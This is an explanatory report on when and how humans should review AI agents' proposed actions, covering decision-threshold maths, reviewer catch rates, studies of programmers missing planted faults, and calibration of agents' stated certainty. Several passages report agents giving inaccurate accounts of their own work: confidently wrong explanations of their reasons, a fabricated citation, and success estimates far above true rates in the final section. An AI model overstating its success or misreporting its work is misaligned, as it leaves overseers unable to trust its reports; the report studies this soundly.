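# Human review of AI agents' diagnoses and proposed actions before execution

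## When is a check worth its cost?

An AI agent is a system that can take actions, such as running commands or sending messages, as well as answer questions. When an agent diagnoses a problem and proposes an action to fix it, the person receiving the proposal can let the action run, refuse it, or have it reviewed first. The best choice depends on how often such proposals are right, what right and wrong actions are worth, and how good the reviewer is. The choice can be calculated from numbers for these quantities, though in practice many of the numbers are guesses.

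### The decision rule

Suppose a proposal is right with probability p. A right action gains B, a wrong one costs L, and doing nothing gives 0. Execution without review is then worth, on average,

pB − (1 − p)L

and this beats doing nothing when p exceeds L/(B + L). If a wrong action costs as much as a right one gains, the bar stands at one half. If it costs twenty times as much, the bar is 20/21, a little over 95%.

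Physicians have the same rule for treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits it to Pauker and Kassirer. Under the rule, a physician should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. With L in place of H, the two expressions are identical. The paper also notes that the rule requires the probability and the stakes to be separate quantities. They are not separate when the disease is the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot, because the clot is then counted twice. Patients may also weigh harms unequally. In one version of the formula, someone who minds the harm of treatment twice as much as the harm of the disease needs twice the probability of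 disease before treatment makes sense.

Inaction scores zero because B and L are both measured against what would happen if nobody acted. When a fault does damage every hour, B is therefore large and the bar drops. With L at 20, raising B from 1 to 6 lowers the bar to 77%.

Now add a reviewer. The catch rate h is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects or corrects, the false rejection rate f is the share of right proposals that the reviewer rejects, and each review costs c. Right proposals survive at the rate 1 − f and wrong ones slip through at the rate 1 − h, so execution after review is worth

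p(1 − f)B − (1 − p)(1 − h)L − c

This gives a correction no more credit than a refusal, and so undervalues reviewers who can repair what they stop.

Take an agent that is right nine times in ten, with B = 1 and L = 20. The reviewer catches 60% of wrong proposals, turns away 5% of right ones and costs 0.1 per proposal. Unreviewed execution yields 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. Reviewed execution yields 0.855 − 0.8 − 0.1 = −0.045. The review removes nearly all of the expected loss, and doing nothing is still slightly better. A catch rate above about 0.62 would reverse that. Over 1,000 proposals the same case looks like this:

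| | Executed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 900 right proposals | 855 | 45 |
| 100 wrong proposals | 40 | 60 |

Of the 895 executed actions, 40 (4.5%) are wrong. The right actions gain 855, the wrong ones lose 800 and the reviews cost 100, for a total of −45. A manager who read only the log of executed actions might still be content, because more than 95% of them are right. Halving the cost of each review would also raise the total to 5.

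With these numbers, review is the best of the three options only when the probability is between about 0.905 and 0.988. Below that range it is better to refuse the action without review, and above it, to let the action run. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (2023) describes a similar range in medicine, where having an imperfect test for tuberculosis splits the single treatment threshold in two. Clinicians rule the disease out without testing below the lower threshold and start treatment without testing above the upper one.

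The band exists only if h − f is greater than c(B + L)/(BL), which is 0.105 in the example. A reviewer who rejects right and wrong proposals at the same rate is discarding them at random, so that review is never the best option, however high the stakes.

A field in a financial record has to hold some value, so the choice is between accepting what the software has read and reviewing it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) analyses this choice. If the field is correct with probability q, and would still be wrong with probability r after a review, then review is worthwhile only when q < 1 − r − c/L, where c is the cost of a review and L is the cost of an error. With r = 0.04 and c = 0.1, a field is worth reviewing if q is below 95.5% when an error costs 20, and below 86% when it costs 1. When an error costs 0.1, no field is worth reviewing. A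 single confidence threshold for every field is therefore wrong for most of them.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) calculates when a simulated robot arm that has failed at a task should act on its own diagnosis and when it should ask a person one question. A repair costs 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. A scripted stand-in for the person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives no help 15% of the time and misleads 5% of the time. Under these conditions, the robot should ask whenever its own diagnosis has less than about a 59% chance of being right. At 40%, the expected cost is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking; at 80%, the figures are 3.0 and 4.8. The threshold falls to 24% when a question costs 6, and asking is never worthwhile when it costs 10. None of the six open vision-language models tested adjusted how often it asked to the cost of a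 question. One asked on every episode at every cost, while another asked on only 19–29% of episodes, even when questions cost the least. Whoever deploys such a system would do better to compute the threshold from measured accuracy than to let the model decide when to ask.

These calculations treat each proposal separately, but a wrong action can spoil later ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a conceptual model in which the harm from an unreviewed action grows with the share of actions that run unreviewed. When the basic harm is a third of the cost of a review, reviewing about a fifth of actions minimizes total cost. The best share rises to 92% when the harm is 0.8 of the cost, and to all actions once the harm exceeds the cost. These parameters are illustrative. The model also assumes that reviewed actions cause no harm, which means that reviewers catch every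 wrong action. A reviewer who catches 60% of them provides only 60% of the protection the model assumes.

### From the diagnosis to the action

The p in the rule is the chance that the action is right, and an agent's certainty often concerns only the diagnosis. Suppose the diagnosis has a 0.9 chance of being right. Given a right diagnosis, the action is right with probability 0.85. Given a wrong one, it is right with probability 0.1, since restarting a server can clear a fault that nobody has understood. Then

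p = 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.775

With the stakes of the earlier example, unreviewed execution now yields −3.7 instead of −1.1, and reviewed execution yields −1.16. The reviewer would need a catch rate of about 0.86, up from 0.62, for approval to beat inaction. Putting 0.9 into the rule on the basis of "90% certain" therefore greatly overstates the case for acting.

The probability p also depends on the agent and the evidence it has. In Pathak and Krishna's simulation, a small classifier could identify the cause of a dropped object 99% of the time from the robot's force sensors, while no classifier using camera images got above 55%. An agent that has only the camera should assume a low p for such faults, even if they are obvious in the force data. Giving it the sensor readings may take less effort than asking a person. When given the readings as text, four of the six models diagnosed these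 faults more accurately than they would have by always guessing the most common cause, though none came near 99%.

### Where the reviewer draws the line

A reviewer can always catch more wrong proposals by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory distinguishes this from skill in recognizing wrong proposals. In the theory, each proposal arouses some degree of suspicion, and the reviewer rejects those that exceed a threshold, or criterion. Wrong proposals arouse more suspicion on average, but the ranges for wrong and correct proposals overlap. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d′. Better evidence or more expertise can raise sensitivity, while changing the threshold only trades missed faults against false rejections.

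If suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, the reviewer in the worked example has a d′ of about 1.9. The same person with the same skill could work at other thresholds:

| False rejection rate | Catch rate | Value per reviewed proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.33 | −0.54 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | −0.045 |
| 0.15 | 0.81 | +0.28 |
| 0.30 | 0.92 | +0.36 |

The last row is close to the best this reviewer can do. When a mistake does twenty times as much harm as a success does good, the reviewer is right to reject three in ten correct proposals, even if this looks like obstruction to whoever is waiting for approval.

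People become less likely to report a fault when faults are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, a task that baggage screeners and radiologists perform. Each comparison was between a condition with targets on 1–30% of trials and one with targets on 40–60%. When targets were rarer, people's threshold for reporting one shifted towards "nothing there" by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets did not reliably change. In the experiments the paper reviews, making targets rarer raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40%. Professionals did not reliably avoid the effect. The smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, and the team could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly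 140 qualifying effects. Still, the threshold shifts in the same direction under every plausible reading of the pooled result.

The habit is hard to correct. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes an attempt with seven remedies, including pairing two searchers and forcing slower answers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) examines another remedy, planted test cases. Researchers also disagree about the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets present on 10% or 50% of trials and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. If they are right, telling reviewers to be stricter will do little to help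 those whose attention has wandered.

This evidence all comes from tasks involving shapes and objects in pictures. Reading a proposed code change or treatment is slower and more deliberate, so it is safer to use catch rates measured on agents' own work in the rule. The direction of the effect still matters, because faults become rarer as agents improve. Suppose p rises to 0.98 and the other stakes stay the same. A reviewer who still has a catch rate of 0.60 and a false rejection rate of 0.05 adds about 0.09 per proposal over unreviewed execution. If those rates fall to 0.33 and 0.01, the reviewer adds about 0.02. It is rational to reject somewhat less readily at that point, since there are more right proposals to lose and fewer wrong ones to stop, but the best threshold would still catch about 68% of faults and reject 8% of right proposals.

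### What a check costs

Checking an answer can take as much work as finding it, but many people assume it takes less, so the cost c is easy to underestimate. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives sudoku as the standard case of a task that is slow to solve but trivial to check. Following someone else's data-processing code, however, can take as long as writing it, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than composing one. A new diet can be proposed in a sentence but takes years to test. Many proposed actions are like the diet in that their effects show only after execution, when advance approval can no longer help.

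Checking something can be harder than producing it. In an extreme example from computer science, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop. A reviewer's task is easier because they don't have to settle every case. They can send an obscure proposal back to the agent and ask for a plainer one. This limits the effort spent on review, but some sound proposals will be rejected. It works less well against a fault that makes a proposal look plain when it isn't. Approval requires establishing that a proposal has no faults, which is usually far harder than confirming a fault that somebody has pointed out.

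*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) is pessimistic about reviewing research work that people delegate to agents. It argues that to judge a 200-line script, a reviewer has to reconstruct what the script is meant to do, trace each step against that purpose, and decide whether each deviation is harmless, all of which the script's writer does along the way. Similarly, checking whether a statistical analysis suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the analysis. The paper gives no measurements to support this argument, but one report from mathematics partly supports it. In *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), mathematicians describe using language models to settle a question, open for nearly 15 years, about a machine-learning algorithm. Reviewing the models' mathematical argument took longer than producing it with them, mainly because their write-ups had gaps and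 ambiguities, but it was still far less work than writing a proof from scratch.

So a check can take more effort than the agent spent on the work but less than a person would need to do it, and only the second comparison matters in deciding whether to use the agent. If c approaches the effort a person would need to do the whole job, the agent has contributed little. Preparation can reduce c. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics problem and a good set of test cases for a program. Someone has to build each of these once and can then use it to check any number of answers.

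On long tasks, the placement of checks matters as well as their number. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. Seven disliked having to confirm only at the end, when one early mistake could have ruined everything after it. Checking every step did not appeal either, and one participant would "rather do it myself". The researchers then built a model that places checks to minimise the total expected time spent confirming, finding the error, correcting it and redoing the work that followed. In a trial with 48 participants, checks at those points cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them.

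### Whether a person improves the result

The rule assumes that a reviewer's decisions carry information. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested something close to that assumption, using 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. On this second comparison, tasks where participants chose among fixed options showed a loss of 0.27, and tasks that involved creating something showed a gain of 0.19, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

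Relative skill made the largest difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples that used the same experimental design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, the AI scored 73%, people 81%, and the two together 90%. The proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. This fits the data, but the experiments did not test it directly. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

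In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, roughly as someone approving an agent's proposal does. So a reviewer who is weaker at the task than the agent will, on average, lower the share of right decisions, and as agents improve, this will be true of more reviewers. This is a serious objection to requiring approval by default, but it isn't decisive, because most of these experiments used measures such as accuracy, which do not weigh a bad action against a missed good one. If the reviewer of the 1,000 proposals rejects 10% of the right ones instead of 5%, 870 decisions are right, compared with 900 if everything runs unreviewed. Review therefore lowers accuracy, but it still raises the expected value per proposal from −1.1 to −0.09. A weaker reviewer can be worth paying when wrong actions are very harmful, but is probably a waste when they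 are easy to undo.

Reviewers might also get better with practice, which few of these experiments allowed for. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found tentative evidence of better results where participants learned how their decisions had turned out. Explanations from the AI were associated with a gain when participants also got such feedback, and with a loss when they did not. The studies differed in other ways too, so this comparison cannot show that feedback caused the gain. In the search experiments, however, Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial made people more likely to miss rare targets, presumably because nearly all of it confirmed that there had been nothing to find. A reviewer whose agent is right 98% of the time would get similar feedback.

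## How do people review an agent's work, and how often do they miss a fault?

The 60% catch rate in the worked example was an assumption. Programming is a good field for measuring the real rate because a researcher can plant a fault in an agent's code and see whether the reviewer removes it. In one such study, programmers fixed 39% of the faults that the supplied tests did not expose, and they were usually confident about the code they got wrong.

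### What developers do

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents, which plan changes, edit files and run commands themselves. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 used agents daily. The developers described four kinds of work: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. This grouping partly reflects the interview questions, which asked what people did before, during and after a run.

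Developers set limits by, for example, writing a file of standing instructions about the codebase or listing things the agent must never delete. One developer called the instructions "the most important asset" and kept revising them. Another used the default settings. Several felt they had little control over how the agent worked, partly because they steered it mostly through prompts.

In joint planning, the agent drafts a plan and the developer questions and corrects it. This comes closest to reviewing a proposal before execution, and developers put effort into it because changing a design is easier than changing finished code. They also split large tasks into pieces that they could test separately. When the agent kept misunderstanding, one developer wrote the core of the code and left the rest to the agent. Developers found it hard to know how much to specify, and could not always tell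 in advance what they would have to spell out, because an agent may not infer, as a human colleague does, that a feature must be secure and easy to maintain.

Few developers watched their agents live. Most never read an agent's reasoning as it worked, and the rest only skimmed it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs such as an unusually long run. One developer found that correcting an agent midway didn't work, and that the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that developers rarely watched because they delegated small tasks, which agents finished quickly. Leaving agents unwatched would be riskier on long tasks.

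Developers talked about reviewing finished work more than about any other kind of supervision. They compared the old and new versions of each file, ran tests and asked the agent for corrections. They found this slow because they had not written the code. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to make a very small change, such as changing a font size. Developers also had to review everything again after each correction, since the agent might have changed something else.

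### Deciding how closely to look

How closely developers reviewed the agent's code depended heavily on what the code was for. One developer, working on part of a larger system, read and approved every line because colleagues would make decisions that relied on somebody knowing exactly how it worked. Another, who was building prototypes for demonstrations, was happy to let the agent "run wild". This roughly matches the decision rule, since an error in a prototype does little harm.

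When reviewing code, developers saved effort with four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, so they could read it instead of the code. They took passing tests as proof that the code was right. They skimmed summaries, lists of functions and diagrams for anything odd. They trusted the agent when the material was new to them. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing lines that "looked legit".

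The first three shortcuts are only as reliable as what the reviewer checks instead of the code. A plan is a poor guide if the agent departs from it, and one developer estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, while sounding very confident. Tests are a better guide if someone has checked that they cover the requirements. One developer argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to read the code. Trusting the agent in areas the reviewer doesn't know well is harder to defend, because it reduces scrutiny where the reviewer is least likely to notice a fault by chance. Another developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt safer when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the agents are right, but both can make the same mistake.

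These were heavy users at well-resourced firms, and 12 of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) provides rougher evidence from a larger group, a survey of 116 people about AI-assisted programming. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line before running it. The most common check was running the code and looking at the output, at 73%, while 27% used unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately. All but one respondent said they had at least once accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. People who said they read more carefully reported this less often (a correlation of −0.53). Both answers are self-reports, and people who seldom check may never learn of some bugs, so the survey could understate the difference.

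### An experiment with silent faults

Interviews and surveys cannot measure what share of faults reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many they missed. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted the faults themselves, after first interviewing 12 regular AI users. Several interviewees said they checked less once a system had done well for a while. Some did not realise they had stopped checking until something visibly went wrong. One started paying attention again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

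In the experiment, 36 programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote its code directly into the file, where participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. They could submit the work only after it passed a set of supplied checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

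The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, one of the agent's solutions was correct, one had a silent fault that the checks didn't catch, and one had a fault that made the checks fail, with a comment that pointed to the problem. The order varied between participants. Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done.

Of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome, participants resolved 28, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the fault:

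| Task | Silent fault | Resolved | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a person's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
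| Merge duplicate tags | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total a member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

With six different faults, the overall rate could easily have been much higher or lower. The researchers had not noticed these differences in difficulty during pilot sessions, which suggests that even people who plant a fault struggle to predict whether others will see it.

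### Where the reviews broke down

The billing task shows what a successful review requires. The code had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancellations, but the faulty version also ignored refunds. Someone who reran the example in the instructions, or asked the agent to check its work, might see nothing wrong. A test with a cancelled charge would also pass, because the code handled cancellations correctly. A test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would expose the fault, since the total should be zero and the code would give $50. The reviewer would then have to notice that $50 was wrong, fix the refund logic and test it again. Reading the code closely could also reveal the fault.

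Dissanayake and colleagues traced every silent-fault task through these stages. The 43 misses ended as follows:

| Where the review stopped | Misses |
|---|---|
| The reviewer ran only the required checks | 6 |
| The reviewer checked further, but only in general ways | 23 |
| The reviewer tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| The reviewer produced evidence of the fault and did not recognise it | 5 |
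| The reviewer recognised the fault but did not repair it | 4 |

Laziness explains few of the misses, since the reviewer did something beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases. Most misses happened because the extra work could not have exposed the fault, however carefully the reviewer did it. Requiring reviewers to "test the code" would have changed few of these outcomes. Asking them to name a requirement that the supplied checks leave out, and to test it, addresses the stage where most reviews failed.

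Some participants handed this part of the work to the agent as well. One pasted in the instructions and told it to handle unusual cases, and another had it write the tests and then ran them. This can work if the person understands what the tests cover. A separate agent dedicated to review may find more. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested such agents on real bugs, each traced back to the code change that had introduced it. The best agent pointed out 64% of the bugs that people had found only after the change was merged. A bug counted as found if it was among the agent's top five comments, so a person would still have to decide which comments were right.

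The experiment counted four reviewers as misses because they recognised a fault but failed to repair it. If they had been approving a proposal, they could have refused it. Counting them as successes raises the catch rate to 32 of 71, or 45%, but this assumes that refusing is easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. An approval screen that accepts with one click but requires a written reason for refusal could therefore lower the catch rate among reviewers who have already noticed a fault.

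### Confidence, time and skill

Participants were nearly as confident when they had missed a silent fault as when they had resolved one, so a supervisor would have learned almost nothing by asking whether they were sure. After each task, participants rated how sure they were that their solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 misses, they chose 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 for resolved faults and 4.12 for missed ones. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94.

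Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more useful. The average rating was 4.14 when they resolved the fault and 3.49 when they missed it. Sixteen participants resolved one silent fault and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. The ratings reflected differences between one person's tasks rather than between people. A low rating from someone who usually gives high ones is a reason to check that task again, but ranking a team by these ratings would be a mistake.

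Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of this gap must be time spent repairing the fault once found, so the figures do not show that five more minutes of looking would have helped. More time also did not always go with more success. People spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the class-times task, where only one of 12 succeeded, and 6.1 minutes on the billing task, where nine did.

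Reviewers also spent more of their time without typing on tasks where they resolved the fault (62%) than on tasks where they missed it (43%). They may have been reading or thinking, though the recordings cannot confirm this. Software that measures attention by clicks and keystrokes could well score successful reviews as less attentive than unsuccessful ones. Eye movements and heart rate, measured with smart glasses and a watch, did not reliably distinguish good reviews from bad ones.

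Participants with more Python skill resolved more of the silent faults. Self-described beginners resolved 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the advanced group's figure is based on about 14 faults. Even if those faults were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to four fifths. People who often delegated work to AI agents were not detectably better at checking it. Less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident.

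### After a visible failure

Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent faults (50%) that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a visible failure renews people's attention only briefly.

Only six people produced the 11 cases, so the data are thin. The pattern also doesn't fully fit the explanation. Participants who had not yet met a visible failure in that round resolved about 39% of silent faults. If attention had risen and then returned to normal, the rate after an intervening correct task should have been close to 39%, but it was far lower. Chance may explain much of the contrast, though it remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in task difficulty. Overall, participants resolved roughly two in five silent faults both before and after the visible failure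 in a round, so there is little reason to expect an occasional visible failure to make reviewers more vigilant for long.

Seeing their results between rounds may have helped participants more. They resolved 10 of 36 silent faults in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but they recognised the fault in 54% of cases instead of 31%. One participant had felt good about all three solutions, learned that one had failed, and concluded that there might be "a trap in the questions". Practice with the tasks could explain some of the gain, and average confidence barely changed. Learning from missed faults is also harder outside a laboratory, because nobody tells reviewers which silent faults they missed. An organisation that wants its reviewers to learn this way has to trace later failures back to the approvals that allowed them.

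### How well reviewers know their own ability

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) asked people separately whether they felt able to check an answer and whether they felt sure of it. They surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each survey included four mathematical problems, from a percentage to a profit calculation with several constraints, and participants could use ChatGPT.

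On the profit problem in the last survey, 93.8% thought their solution was correct and 80.0% said they could prove it, but only 11 of 23 answers (47.8%) were correct. In the first survey, 63.6% thought they were right, and accuracy was 50%. Between the two surveys, the share who consulted ChatGPT on this problem grew from 41% to 64%.

The gap is large, but it appears only on the hardest problem. On one of the other three problems in that survey, 90.9% said they could prove their answer and 95.2% were right. On the second, both figures were 81.0%, and on the third they were 71.4% and 66.7%. The percentages may describe different people, because the confidence questions were meant for those who had used ChatGPT, while accuracy covers everyone who gave an answer. Nobody had to produce the proof. With so few participants and no group working without AI, the study cannot show that using ChatGPT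 caused the overconfidence. It does suggest that people judge their ability to check answers reasonably well on ordinary problems but badly on the hardest ones, where they most need help.

A larger experiment had a similar result. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 programmers short assertions written by AI. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result, for instance that a list is in order. Participants saw a function that worked correctly and judged whether the assertion described it accurately. They recognised 74% of correct assertions and 49% of incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether their judgment was right or wrong.

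In the worked example's terms, this is a catch rate of 0.49 and a false rejection rate of 0.26, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6, compared with 1.9 for the reviewer in that example. People did worst on a function that returns the items two lists have in common. Of those who saw its correct assertion, 92% accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed that it was wrong.

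Ten more programmers then reasoned aloud, which helps explain the result. They often looked for a counterexample to an assertion, but usually only after they had begun to suspect it, so they seldom tested assertions that looked plausible. When participants mentioned a gut feeling, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. Much the same step is missing in the billing task, where a person who does not suspect the refund logic has no reason to try a refund. Written explanations of the assertions did not help overall, so what to show a reviewer needs to be chosen carefully.

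### Would experts do better?

Most participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were intermediate programmers, all were aged 19 to 35, and none had to work with the code afterwards. An experienced engineer who knows the system would probably catch more. The results by skill level and some research from other fields support this. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. The four studies that found no bias all used experts on tasks that resembled their real work. Three other studies with such experts found a much weaker bias. Several of the studies with stronger effects had recruited online workers, who had no stake in the task and had reason to hurry.

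*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a similar difference between people at West Point, the United States Military Academy, and the general public. When an AI gave wrong advice on an easy identification task, the West Point group's odds of following it were about 60% lower than the public's, after adjusting for age, sex, trust in AI, performance in practice rounds and other factors. The comparison cannot separate the effect of military training from differences in who enters the academy.

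The main evidence on the other side comes from Kaufman and colleagues. Two thirds of their participants were professional developers, yet neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted who judged the assertions correctly. One way to reconcile the findings is that experts benefit from knowing a particular system and how it tends to fail. The functions in that experiment were small textbook exercises, so participants' past work gave them no such knowledge. If this is right, a senior engineer from another team may be a weaker reviewer than people would expect from the job title. Familiarity does not fully protect reviewers either, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes medical diagnosis among the settings with evidence of automation bias.

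The experiments also differ from approval before execution in what the reviewer can do. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had finished code they could run as often as they liked, and 26 of the 28 repairs followed a check aimed at a specific requirement. A reviewer asked to approve deleting customer records cannot delete them first to see what happens. Without a copy of the system to test on, that reviewer cannot use the experiment's most productive method and has to rely on reading.

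Reviewers might catch more faults when the stakes are higher. One participant said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have checked a serious one more. But the participants had only six tasks, whereas a working reviewer may face dozens of requests a day and tire of them. Faults were also far more common than they would be with a good agent. Half of the agent's solutions that passed the supplied checks at the first attempt had a silent fault. People tend to report a smaller share of faults when faults are rare, so the same programmers might well catch less than 39% in daily work.

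Under the decision rule, the lower the catch rate, the more often the agent must be right before approval beats doing nothing. With the other numbers of the worked example unchanged, the agent must be right more than 90.5% of the time at the assumed catch rate of 60%, 91.1% at the advanced programmers' 57%, and 93.5% at the overall rate of 39%. At the beginners' 17%, the threshold is 95.2%, the same as with no reviewer.

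## How well does an agent's stated certainty match its success?

The decision rule requires the probability that a proposal is right, and an agent will estimate it if asked. In most published tests the estimate is too high, often by 20 percentage points or more. In coding it is also a poor guide to which work will succeed. But results vary widely between models and tasks, and one recent model tends to underrate its own work.

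### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's stated certainty is calibrated when it matches the observed rate of success, so that 80% of the proposals the agent rates at 80% are right. Discrimination is how well the stated certainty separates right proposals from wrong ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual measures of both. In the formulas below, c is the agent's stated certainty in a proposal, and y is 1 if the proposal is right and 0 if it is wrong.

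The expected calibration error (ECE) groups n proposals into bins by stated certainty, such as 80–90%, and takes the gap in each bin between the success rate and the average certainty. Bins with more proposals count for more:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |success rate in bin b − mean certainty in bin b|

The Brier score is the average squared distance between certainty and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (c − y)²

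Zero is the best value for both. The Brier score responds to discrimination as well as calibration, while the ECE responds only to calibration. A third measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), covers discrimination alone. It is the chance that a right proposal, picked at random, has a higher stated certainty than a wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

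Random numbers score 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

Suppose three agents each submit ten proposals, of which six are right and four are wrong. In this table, every distinct certainty has its own bin:

| Agent | Stated certainty | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Graded | 0.8 for five (four right), 0.4 for five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
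| Inflated | 0.95 for the six right, 0.85 for the four wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The constant agent always states its average success rate, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't help a reviewer decide which proposals to check. A reviewer who has time for only four must pick them at random and will find 1.6 wrong ones on average. With the graded agent, checking four proposals rated 40% finds an average of 2.4 wrong ones. With the inflated agent, the four lowest-rated proposals are all wrong, even though the agent rated them 85%. Choosing among these agents by Brier score would rule out the inflated agent, the only one whose ratings perfectly separate right proposals from wrong ones.

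The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If a single bin covered everything from 0.8 to 1, the inflated agent's ECE would fall from 0.37 to 0.31, even with the same stated certainties.

A low calibration error doesn't show that an agent can tell which of its answers are correct. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a verifier accepted only about 2% of Claude Opus 4.8's proofs on 398 tasks in theoretical computer science. The model's calibration error, measured with a variant of ECE, was also about 2 percentage points, but it could have achieved this by giving every proof a tiny chance of being correct. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest effort setting, had a larger calibration error of 10.8 points, even though the verifier accepted far more of its proofs (18.1%).

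### Estimates before, during and after coding

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues collected estimates of success at several points in a coding agent's work. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that require changes to about four files on average.

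A second agent, running on the same model, made the estimates. It could read and search the code but not run it, so it was in much the same position as a person approving a change before execution. Before the coding agent started work, the second agent saw the task and the existing code. Afterwards, it also saw the patch, the set of changes the coding agent proposed. In another condition, it was told to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

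| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
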